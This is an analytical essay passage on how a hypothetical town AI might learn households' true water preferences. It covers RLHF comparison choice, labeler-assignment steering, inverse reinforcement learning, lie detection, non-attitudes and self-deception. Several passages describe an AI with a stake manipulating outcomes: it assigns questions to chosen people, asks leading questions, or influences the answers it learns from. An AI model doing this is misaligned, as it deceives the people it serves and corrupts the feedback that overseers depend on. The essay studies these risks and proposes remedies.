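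Whoever chooses the questions can steer the result, just as the people answering them can. Suppose a third of the town ranks the options as ban, meters, price rise; another third ranks them as meters, price rise, ban; and the rest rank them as price rise, ban, meters. Two-thirds of households prefer the ban to meters, two-thirds prefer meters to the price rise, and two-thirds prefer the price rise to the ban. If the AI never asks anyone to compare the price rise with the ban, the ban comes first. If it never asks anyone to compare the ban with meters, meters come first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle of this kind, which voting theorists call the Condorcet paradox, to show that the result of RLHF depends on which comparisons are in the data.

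The person in charge can have a similar effect by choosing who answers which question. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who can each judge one chatbot response for safety. Alice tends to be the stricter of the two about health, and Bob about politics. If Alice judges the health response and Bob the political one, both responses are more likely to be judged unsafe than if Alice and Bob swap. Either way, each person judges one response honestly, and each response gets one judgment.

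Liu and colleagues tested this on existing judgments by choosing which ones to use for training. A program predicted each person's judgments from their past ones, then assigned people to items to push the trained model's scores up or down. It had to preserve each person's workload and the number of judgments per item, as well as the demographic make-up of each panel in the chatbot data. It had no access to the new judgments when it made the assignments.

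For comparison, they trained models on assignments that ignored people's past judgments. The table shows how many more or fewer items the steered models flagged as unsafe, or as highly hazardous for the road videos.

| Training data | Change in items flagged (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, smaller dataset, first split | +63 | 48 to 77 |
| Chatbot safety, smaller dataset, second split | +5 | 0.05 to 13 |
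| Chatbot safety, larger dataset, 3 judgments per person | +9 | 5 to 13 |
| Chatbot safety, larger dataset, 9 judgments per person | +6 | −3 to 14 |
| Road videos, steered upwards | +12 | 9 to 17 |
| Road videos, steered downwards | −9 | −14 to −6 |

The 63-point change is exceptional. Dividing the same 350 items differently produced the 5-point change, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which items the model learns from. The 6-point change could be due to chance, and an earlier comparison with only two ordinary assignments gave a change of −6 points. On the road videos, average hazard ratings moved by only about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction, but this changed many flags, presumably because many videos were close to the cut-off.

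The steering depends on knowing what each person is strict about. Someone who is equally strict about everything doesn't help the person assigning the tasks, because her workload is fixed and she will be just as strict whichever tasks she gets. On the road videos, the gap between the models steered up and those steered down was 7 points. The gap disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's record so that it no longer showed which videos had received the high and low ratings. The gap also grew with the length of the record, from 2.3 points with 16 past ratings per person to 7 points with 288.

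In the smaller chatbot dataset, the computer had 100 past judgments from each person and assigned only three new ones. Few organisations may have that much data on each labeler, though a company that employs the same people for months could.

The most effective remedy in these tests was to set half of the assignments by a public rule that ignored past judgments. This cut the gap on the road videos from 7 points to 2.8, and from 9 to 3.5 with a different model. Requiring each person to judge a set number of items of each type reduced the gap by about 2 points on the videos but had no clear benefit on the chatbot data. Adjusting the finished model's scores against a separate set of judgments also gave mixed results.

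The town's AI both assigns the questions and learns from the answers. If it keeps a record of what each household has said over the years, it could get the hosepipe ban it favours by asking gardeners about meters and people without gardens about the ban. Checking that every household answered the same number of questions wouldn't reveal this. The town could assign all the questions, or at least half, by public draw, then let the AI assign any that remain.

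## Can an AI infer hidden motives without trusting the answers?

The town's AI could also try to infer what households want from what they do, instead of relying on what they say. It has data on when each household waters its garden and how much water it used in the last drought. It would treat a "no" on the survey as one more piece of behaviour to explain.

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which dates from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a machine works out how to behave. IRL instead starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

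To infer motives from behavior, the AI needs an assumption about how people's preferences affect their choices. Early work assumed that people choose the best option available. Later work mostly assumes that they choose better options more often, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a household has a tap with no meter and leaves it shut on 18 evenings out of 20. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving the water scores ln(18/2), or 2.2 points, more than taking it. The AI can use this figure to predict what the household would do in situations it has never observed, which it couldn't do by copying the household's habits.

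But the 2.2 measures concern for the neighbours only if the household thought nobody was looking. If fear of being seen contributed 3 points, then without that fear the household would prefer taking the water by 0.8 points, and would take it on about 14 evenings out of 20. Both explanations fit the 18 evenings equally well.

### Why behaviour isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They also make the very generous assumption that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation.

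Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the behaviour the person shows. An AI with no further assumptions therefore can't rule out that the household loves water, hates it or cares only about something else. Whatever the AI does, at least one of these reward functions would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

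Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Some absurd explanations turn out to be among the shortest:

| What the household wants | How it pursues this |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It does what it does regardless of what it wants |
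| To do exactly what it does at each moment | It always picks the best option |
| To avoid everything it does | It always picks the worst option |

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the household's behaviour. A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as how strong each of the household's biases is in different situations. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

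Simplicity also can't distinguish the true explanation from its opposite. If a household wants to protect the reservoir and is fairly good at it, the AI can explain the same behavior by saying that the household wants to drain the reservoir and is bad at it to exactly the same degree. Written as programs, the two explanations are almost the same length.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the result holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense Armstrong and Mindermann define. They argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are longer than absurd ones. But the mirror-image problem doesn't depend on that claim. More data won't solve it, because the AI in the proof already knows everything the person would do.

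People nevertheless guess each other's motives all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI can't derive these assumptions from behaviour alone, so somebody has to build them in.

### Two explanations for a no

In the town, a household that says no may be honest and generous, or it may be selfish and concealing it. Armstrong describes a similar puzzle in *Learning and manipulating learning*, a variation on "Cake or Death". The AI can ask one of two guards what people prefer, but one of them always lies. If the guard says "cake", either he is truthful and people prefer cake, or he is a liar and people prefer death. The answer rules out half of the possibilities, but the AI still doesn't know which one people prefer.

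The household, unlike the guard, also does things besides answering.

| Situation | Honest and generous | Selfish and concealing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI asks | Says no | Says no |
| A neighbour can see the tap | Leaves the water | Leaves the water |
| It believes nobody can find out | Leaves the water | Takes the water |

Only the last situation separates selfish households from generous ones. Suppose a selfish household would use an unwatched tap on 70% of evenings, and a generous one would do so on 5%, perhaps by forgetting to turn it off. After a household answers no, the chance that it is selfish is 33%. If the AI then observes it for one evening, that chance rises to 88% if the household uses the tap and falls to 14% if it doesn't.

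The 70% and the 5% are themselves normative assumptions. Someone could insist that generous people are weak-willed when alone and would also use the tap on 70% of evenings. The AI would then learn nothing from watching the tap. Most people would find this far-fetched, but they would be relying on their knowledge of human beings, and they could not prove themselves right from any record of tap use.

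A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows how the same action can come from opposite motives. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting as though he has that hand. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and trust the odds that he doesn't have it, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and trust his confident manner. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which motive she has, but interpreting that game also requires assumptions about how people behave.

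Another way to break the tie is to assume that takers admit it only when the benefit of a candid answer outweighs the risk of exposure, while generous households say no regardless of the risk. The AI could then promise different levels of confidentiality to randomly chosen groups. If 10% say yes under weak protection and 25% under strong protection, the assumption implies that at least 15% of households are takers who hide it when protection is weak. This is a minimum for the whole town. It doesn't identify the households, and some takers may still hide under strong protection.

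### Can anyone specify the right assumptions?

Armstrong debated this online with Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on training an AI from human comparisons. Armstrong worried that an AI learning people's values might manipulate what they say. Christiano thought this could be avoided by specifying a model of how people's reports come about. In his model, people's preferences exist before the AI acts, and what they say depends on those preferences and on other influences, including the AI. If the AI knows that it forced someone to give an answer, it will know that the answer isn't evidence of the person's preferences. If it doesn't know that its actions affect answers, it has no reason to try to influence them. Christiano said he couldn't construct an AI that reasoned correctly from such a model and still manipulated people in this way.

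Armstrong replied that he hadn't seen a decent model of this kind. With a bad model, an AI can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose someone threatens a man with a gun and orders him to report that he is as happy as he could be. An AI with a sensible model would conclude that he is lying. But an AI that assumes people are fully rational and treats what they say as evidence of what they like would conclude that he enjoys being threatened, and it might threaten more people to please them.

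Christiano agreed that specifying how observations relate to preferences is very difficult, but said that IRL researchers expect to build models that are good enough. He thought Armstrong should challenge that expectation directly. They largely agreed that a good model would prevent the manipulation, but disagreed about whether anyone could write one.

The man with the gun is an easy case because everyone knows how fear affects his answer. In the town, the AI would need to know how much each household fears its neighbours and how much it fears a meter. Christiano's picture correctly shows where preferences and fears belong, but somebody still has to specify how strong each one is. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher (Dragan, 2024), makes a related point. An AI that remains uncertain about what people want is less likely to jump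 to conclusions, but it will still infer the wrong thing if their feedback is systematically biased.

Language models have made part of the problem easier since 2017. They are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people guessing each other's motives, so they have probably absorbed many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. Dragan thinks such models increasingly capture what people care about. The difficulty is extracting that knowledge and making it the AI's goal. In one of her examples, a model gave opposite answers to a moral question depending on whether it also had to explain itself. Even if a model has learned that frightened people lie, it can't tell from that alone how frightened these 1,000 households are.

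### A lie detector for values

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong suggests basing an assumption about people's values on how they lie. Most people have seen someone grimace and hesitate while claiming a value he obviously doesn't hold. He has no obvious reason to be nervous, since nobody can check what he values. Armstrong's explanation is that people have a mental model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts, so lying about them triggers the same responses as lying about facts.

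If that is right, developers could train an AI to recognise lies about factual matters, where they can check the truth. They could then have it look for likely lies in a large collection of statements about morals and preferences, without telling it what anyone truly values.

One reader objected that many people who claim values they don't have aren't lying. They sincerely think of themselves as kind or fond of animals, and don't notice how often they act otherwise. A lie detector can't detect this self-deception, so the proposal applies at most to the households that know they would take the water.

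Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) ran an approximate test of Armstrong's assumption in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*. They used true and false statements about people's memories, their plans, and their opinions on subjects such as abortion. When they trained a language model on opinions, it correctly classified 83% of opinions from people who weren't in its training data. When they trained it on memories and plans instead, it got only 49% of the opinions right, no better than chance. A smaller version of the model got 53%.

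People's wording evidently changed when they lied about opinions, but not in the same way as when they lied about memories and plans. Concrete words, for example, were more typical of true statements about plans but of false statements about opinions. To train a detector for opinions, the researchers needed examples of people lying about opinions, which Armstrong's proposal aimed to do without. The models were small by current standards, so a larger one might transfer better, though the larger of the two did worse on opinions.

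Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a statement and say whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. Detectors that did well on other collections of lies performed close to chance on these arguments, in both German and English. With a simple prompt, language models called most of the arguments honest, and they often justified their answers by whether the argument was factually correct. Checking factual correctness is little help in judging a household's statement about its own motives.

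These two studies used only text, but Armstrong had faces and hesitations in mind. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) offers some evidence about video. It describes an earlier study by Markowitz and Levine in which an AI watched recordings of people. The AI tended to believe people giving opinions about their friends and to disbelieve people denying that they had cheated. Because a detector's bias can change with the subject, one that works on statements of fact can't be assumed to work on statements about feelings.

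Brain scans offer Armstrong slightly more support. *Sex, Lies and fMRI* found that lying about general facts and lying about oneself involved some of the same brain regions, but also some different ones. However, the participants' lies about themselves concerned personal information, not their values.

### How well do people and machines detect lies?

People are poor at detecting lies. They correctly tell a stranger's lies from truths about 54% of the time, according to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, and police officers, judges and psychiatrists do no better. Trained software can do better on a particular set of statements. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of interview transcripts in which untrained people were right 54.7% of the time, experts 59.4%, and machine-learning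 programs between 69% and 77%.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), the largest review so far, combined results from 3,653 programs tested on 97 datasets. It estimated a similar average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Methods in which people score statements by hand reach about 70%, so Loconte, Festor and colleagues, who wrote the review, suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75%. Large language models did slightly worse than older, simpler programs, possibly because most researchers had only prompted them, not trained them for the task.

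Even 74.4% may be too optimistic for the town. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth anyone could fully check, and accuracy fell by almost five percentage points when researchers tested a program on a different dataset. Accuracy fell much further in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* (Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues, 2018), which studied lies about weekend plans. Like the reservoir question, these lies concern what people will do. The program classified over 80% of people correctly in the first experiment and 63% in a second one with new people.

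Markowitz and Levine tested four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements. Half of the time, the models could consult research papers on one of seven theories of lying. The models made 39,200 judgments and were right about 54.5% of the time, with or without the papers. The choice of theory affected their suspicion much more than their accuracy. With papers on one theory they judged 88% of statements to be true, and with papers on another only 32%. At those rates, an AI in the town would suspect about 120 households with the first set of papers and about 680 with the second.

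Stronger models have appeared since, and the 2026 review covers only work published by March 2025, so today's best models may do better. But more capable programs haven't helped much over the past 25 years, and the words may not contain enough information. The town's survey provides even less, since a household answers with a single "no". The AI would have to ask the household to explain its answer before there was anything to analyse.

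### An 80% detector in the town

Suppose better protection has persuaded another 100 takers to answer honestly, so 200 of the 400 now say yes and the other 200 falsely say no. Lies then make up 20% of the town's 1,000 answers. The AI runs a detector that correctly classifies 80% of lies and 80% of honest answers. It flags 160 of the 200 liars but also 160 of the 800 honest households, so half of the flagged households are honest.

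| Detector's accuracy | Liars flagged (of 200) | Honest households flagged (of 800) | Chance that a flagged household lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 110 | 360 | 23% |
| 74% | 148 | 208 | 42% |
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 95% | 190 | 40 | 83% |

The AI can improve on this a little by ignoring flags on households that said yes, since they have no obvious reason to lie. Of the 280 households still flagged, 160 (57%) have lied. But the AI could also judge 80% of all answers correctly by assuming that everyone is honest. The problem gets worse as lies become rarer. In the 2026 review, when 90% of a dataset belonged to one category, programs were right about 84% of the time on average, and could have reached 90% by always guessing that category.

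An AI may still estimate the total accurately when its detector often misjudges individual households. If it knows that the detector is right 80% of the time, it can work backwards from the 320 flags, just as it does from the yeses of households with a spinner. With x liars, it should expect 0.8x + 0.2(1,000 − x) flags, and setting this equal to 320 gives x = 200. Chance would typically shift this estimate by only about 20 households. Adding the 200 yeses gives 400 takers, the true figure.

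But this works only if the AI uses the correct accuracy for this particular kind of lie. If its detector is right 80% of the time about facts but only 55% of the time about motives, it will flag 470 households. If the AI still assumes 80% accuracy, it will estimate 450 liars and 650 takers. To measure the real accuracy, it would need a group of households whose motives it already knew.

Human reviewers don't seem to help much either. In an earlier experiment described by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, a program was right 69% of the time, but letting people overrule or adjust its verdicts reduced accuracy to chance. In their own experiment, 373 people saw statements with an AI's verdicts and departed from those verdicts more when the AI was confident, especially if it had judged the statement a lie. The researchers think people overrate their ability to spot lies and are reluctant to accuse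 others. Half of the statements in that experiment were lies, but some of that reluctance would be sensible where most people are honest.

### When people expect to be read

All of this assumes that people behave as usual while the AI studies them. Once households know that it infers motives from their behaviour, takers have a reason to act like generous households. If a taker stands to lose £800 of goodwill, a chance of being watched above 5% is enough to deter them from taking £40 worth of unmetered water. A trial with secret taps might work once, but after the town hears about it, people will suspect that any broken meter is a test.

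Leaving one tap shut costs a household only £40, a small price for a good reputation. As in assistance games, where a robot learns from what people do for themselves, people have less reason to mislead when doing so requires a bigger sacrifice. Years of restraint through several droughts would be better evidence than restraint on one dry evening. But innocent households may also change their habits. Someone who likes to water the garden at midnight might stop because it looks suspicious, which would leave the town worse off without the AI learning anything.

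Written explanations are even easier to disguise. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), a language model reworded lies so that a detector accepted about 91% of them as true. A household could do the same with any chatbot. Brain scans wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* found that people's beliefs about whether a lie detector was on changed activity in some brain regions involved in making false claims. A detector developed with people who didn't feel under scrutiny may therefore perform differently on people who do.

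People can most reliably pass an AI's test for hidden motives by believing their own story. A household that convinces itself it would never touch the water can say so without hesitation, and an AI that rewards convincing denials gives people a reason to believe their own.

Even if a detector were perfect, people could object that they are entitled to keep some motives private. A spinner lets a household decide how much the AI can learn from its answer, whereas a detector infers motives whether or not the household agrees. A household that the AI wrongly flags also cannot prove its innocence, because the accusation concerns what it would do in a situation that may never arise.

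The AI could reduce the intrusion by using the detector only to estimate a total and deleting each verdict immediately. Households would have to trust it to do so, and it would still have analysed their private explanations. A less intrusive way to set the reserve is to compare the water leaving the reservoir with the total on everyone's meters. After allowing for leaks, the difference shows how much unmetered water the town takes. This wouldn't show what people would do in perfect secrecy, but it doesn't require judging any household's honesty.

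## Do people have a settled preference to reveal?

A spinner, a payment or a lie detector can help only if the household knows whether it would take the water. Some households may never have thought about it, and others may be sincerely mistaken about themselves. Survey researchers encountered the first problem when they asked the same Americans the same political questions several times.

### Opinions made up for the interviewer

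The political scientist Philip Converse studied a group of Americans who answered surveys in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. National opinion had hardly moved. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did, which would be odd if they had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random, to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

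In Converse's model, a share *s* of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else guesses. Half of the guessers pick the same side twice by luck, so the share of people who give the same answer twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

If that share is 13 in 20, or 65%, then *s* is 30% and the other 70% are guessing.

Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) reviews the debate that followed. The model fitted one question, on the role of government in power and housing, almost perfectly, but fitted the others less exactly. Critics such as Christopher Achen thought people had real and stable opinions, and that their answers varied because the questions were poor. Smith objects that both sides distinguished too sharply between having an opinion and having none. Opinions range from firm to faint to absent, and someone who first thinks about an issue during the interview may still give a sincere answer.

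Other evidence suggests that surveys hide a lot of uncertainty. Smith reports that when interviewers explicitly offer "don't know" as an answer, the share of people who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In one survey that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know when that answer wasn't offered, and 22.4% said so when it was.

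The town's form offered only yes and no, so some of the 900 noes may have meant "don't know". The problem is probably milder than in Converse's surveys, because people tend to answer more consistently when a question is concrete and close to everyday life. A household has more reason to have a view about its own tap than about federal housing policy.

### Preferences built on the spot

People can also form a preference while they are answering. The psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed the evidence for this in 1995. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had run one of the best-known experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered pairs of bets such as this one:

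| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| **Safer bet** | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips |
| **Long shot** | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips |

Both bets win nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. Each gambler also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

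Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, while people making a choice pay more attention to the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and drew up 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted in their experiments. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

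Slovic describes another experiment, closer to the reservoir example, in which people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. About 41% reversed their ranking this way. People look for reasons when they choose, and they can find nobler reasons for clean air than for a computer. When they set a price, they think of what computers cost. So they needn't have been pretending when they chose clean air, though an AI looking for hidden self-interest might conclude that they chose it for show and that the price revealed what they really wanted.

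The casino result supports this more innocent explanation, because neither bet makes a gambler look generous. The wish to look good may still have contributed to the result of the clean air experiment. If a household in the town chooses to leave the water but then puts a higher price on the water than on its neighbours' supply, the AI can't assume the first answer was a lie.

*Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1988) argues that when people don't know what they want, the questioner helps create the value he records. He may confuse them, which adds random error, or hint at the correct answer, which biases everyone's answers in the same direction. He may also make their views sound clearer and stronger than they are, as the reservoir form does when it records "probably not, but it depends on the summer" as a no.

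Slovic cites advice that designers of environmental surveys should act as architects, helping respondents build a view they can defend, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. They would take respondents through each consideration separately and then help them combine the considerations. The town's AI could ask a household first about money, then about fairness, and then about the risk of a dry summer. The household would give a better-considered answer, but the AI would have more chances to influence that answer, and an AI with a stake in it might use those chances to ask leading questions.

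People hold some values before anyone asks about them. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) say in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people build specific preferences from more basic values. According to *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* (2011), researchers often regard core values as relatively stable. A household may have cared about both money and fairness for years without ever deciding how much of one it would give up for the other, and it has to decide at once to answer the reservoir question.

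### Testing the people who train AI

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to labelers. They argue that developers should check whether labelers' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer, with examples in which one labeler scored the same chatbot response more than once on a 100-point scale.

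| Kind of answer | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with care |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the labelers |
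| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85, which suggests a real but unsettled view | Train on it, and allow for people who disagree |

To tell these apart, they suggest that developers ask the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask about several things that involve the same value. A genuine preference should produce mostly consistent answers in all four tests.

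Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100.

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a labeler had scored identical responses at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent scores. They also classified cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so a greeting was almost certain to count as a non-attitude.

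PluriHarms contains three pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One labeler rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Filtering out the less consistent labelers appears to flip the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for about 11% of requests, rather than the 18.6% reported in their most striking result. According to their appendix, they repeatedly drew five labelers for each request and took the majority view. When they drew only from the more consistent half, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed, compared with 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure seems to count both, since they add up to 28, or 18.7%.

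Li and colleagues deliberately picked mostly borderline requests, where a few people can change the majority. A dataset with more clear-cut requests would probably show fewer flips.

Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of consistency is also indirect, since nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. By this measure, someone who rates every privacy request at about 70 and every financial one at about 30 looks very consistent. Someone who gives a mild privacy request 20 and a serious one 90 may be judging more carefully but looks less consistent.

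On average, the more consistent half of raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average rating by about 6.6 points and make the trained AI somewhat stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

### Consistent liars and honest waverers

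A consistency test can't detect someone who gives the same false answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. If one labeler always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both pass the test even though they are answering different questions.

Suppose the town's households look like this:

| Households | Number | Answer when asked |
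|---|---|---|
| Would leave the water | 560 | Always no |
| Would take it and hide this | 300 | Always no |
| Would take it and admit this | 60 | Always yes |
| Torn, and would take it about half the time | 80 | Yes half the time |

On a given evening, about 400 of 1,000 households would take the water, but only about 100 say yes when the AI asks. The other 300 conceal that they would take it. If the AI asks everyone twice, about 40 torn households change their answer. The AI drops those 40 as unreliable, although they answered honestly, and keeps all 300 concealers. The share of households saying yes then falls from 10% to about 8%, which is further from the true share of 40%.

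Asking twice is still useful if the AI keeps the changed answers. With 40 changes, it can use Converse's model to estimate that about 80 households are undecided, but it learns nothing about the 300.

The AI would learn more about them by changing the level of protection between the two surveys, but a filter for inconsistency would treat any changed answers as noise.

### Hiding a motive from oneself

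A household that has fooled itself also passes every consistency test. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others, and *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) develops this theory. Someone who believes his own story doesn't show the signs of conscious lying that might give him away. Self-deception also spares him the mental effort of lying, and if the truth comes out, other people may punish him less. More generally, people who think too highly of themselves come across as more confident, which has social advantages.

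Von Hippel and Trivers suggest that one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived because people can have unconscious memories and attitudes that differ from their conscious ones. For example, a householder might have used an unmetered tap in the last drought but not consciously remember it when the AI asks.

Other accounts of self-deception don't assume that people have hidden knowledge. People may pay more attention to flattering evidence and stop looking once they like what they have found. The householder never reads his water bill, so he never learns how much he used. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, an AI might detect the hidden motive through an indirect test. But if the householder never looked, he has no hidden knowledge for a test to find.

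There is good evidence that people think they are less selfish than they are. In experiments by Carlson and colleagues, for example, some participants remembered giving more than they had. Batson's coin experiments are weaker evidence, because people who cheated on the toss may have known they were cheating.

The evidence that people flatter themselves in order to fool others is weaker. Carlson's participants divided money with anonymous partners, so they had hardly anyone to fool, and the wish to think well of themselves explains the result just as well. Von Hippel and Trivers predict that people will flatter themselves more when they expect to have to convince somebody. If people are only protecting their self-image, that expectation should make no difference.

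The theory also depends on conscious liars running a real risk of giving themselves away. Yet people are poor at spotting strangers' lies, so most liars seem to have little need to believe their own lies. A defender could reply that neighbours who have known each other for ten years are harder to fool than strangers in a laboratory.

### Preference inversion

The writer Ben Hoffman makes the stronger and more speculative claim that threats can make people endorse and pursue the opposite of what they would otherwise want. Hoffman calls this preference inversion. In Kuran's theory of preference falsification, by contrast, people still know what they privately want. One example of inversion is people who learned as children that sex is bad and dirty, and who have difficulty with it after they marry, even though their community then approves of it. Hoffman suggests that groups that instil such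 preferences may survive because their members are more willing to take risks for the group.

Hoffman starts from observations of chimpanzees. A subordinate male courting a female covered the signs of his arousal when a dominant male appeared. But the chimpanzee evidently still wanted the female, so this is an example of concealment. The difficulties after marriage fit Hoffman's idea better, though they could also come from anxiety rather than a reversal of what the person wants.

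Hoffman also needs a standard for deciding which preference is real, and uses the person's interests as a living organism. A monk who has thought carefully about celibacy could reasonably reject that standard. An AI that adopted it could dismiss any unselfish answer as the result of threats, and nothing the household said or did would count as evidence against that explanation.

If preference inversion does occur, it wouldn't affect the reserve. A household that had learned to dread taking more than its share would say no and would also leave an unwatched tap alone, so the AI would be right to count that household as a no.

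### Why protection and payment don't help

Suppose that 200 of the town's 300 false noes are deliberate and the other 100 come from households that believe what they say. If the AI offers perfect protection and everyone trusts it, the 200 will join the 100 households that already said yes, and the AI will estimate that 30% of households would take the water. That estimate still misses the 100 households that believe their own noes, and a better spinner wouldn't change their answers because they aren't saying no out of fear.

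Larger payments won't close the gap either. The Bayesian truth serum pays people to report what they believe, and these households believe they would leave the water alone. A strategyproof rule wouldn't help, because it only removes reasons to lie, and these households had none.

Paying for accuracy may help when an answer can be checked, because it gives people a reason to reconsider it. That may be partly why people misremembered less in Carlson's online experiment, which paid more strictly for accuracy. The AI could pay a household for correctly estimating its water use last August and then show it the meter reading, but there is no comparable record of what the household would do in perfect secrecy.

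A vivid scenario like FeldmanHall's, or a warning like Lee's cheap talk script, might do more than protection or payment. Such scenarios and warnings help people predict their own behaviour without assuming that they are hiding anything.

The AI can also use evidence that doesn't depend on self-knowledge, such as the total drawn from a random sample of unmetered taps. Suppose 30% of households say under full protection that they would take the water for a sum small enough to test, but the taps show that 40% do. If the households trusted the protection, fear doesn't explain the difference. Some may have fooled themselves, and others may not have decided until they were standing at the tap.

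## Should an AI act on the self-interest people hide?

Suppose a household tells the AI that neighbours should share water and that it would never take extra. In August its meter breaks, and it takes £1,000 worth of extra water because it believes nobody will ever know. The AI finds out anyway. To set the water reserve, the AI only has to predict what the household will do, so it should rely on the household's actual water use rather than what it said. But the AI also makes decisions on the household's behalf, such as how to ration water in a drought, and for those it has to decide whether to treat sharing or personal gain as what the household values.

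### The case for counting it

The household really would be better off with the water, and an AI that ignores this misjudges its welfare. This matters most if the AI adds up everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the usual argument for adding them up to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose the AI and all the people it serves meet the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk, the people share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

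U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare only. If people also include their concern for others, the total can favour the wrong option. Suppose a spare tank of water is worth £60 to household A and £50 to household B. B reports only its own benefit, but A is generous and values B's benefit as much as its own. The AI then counts B's £50 twice, giving totals of £60 for giving the tank to A and £100 for giving it to B. B gets the tank, although A would have gained more from it.

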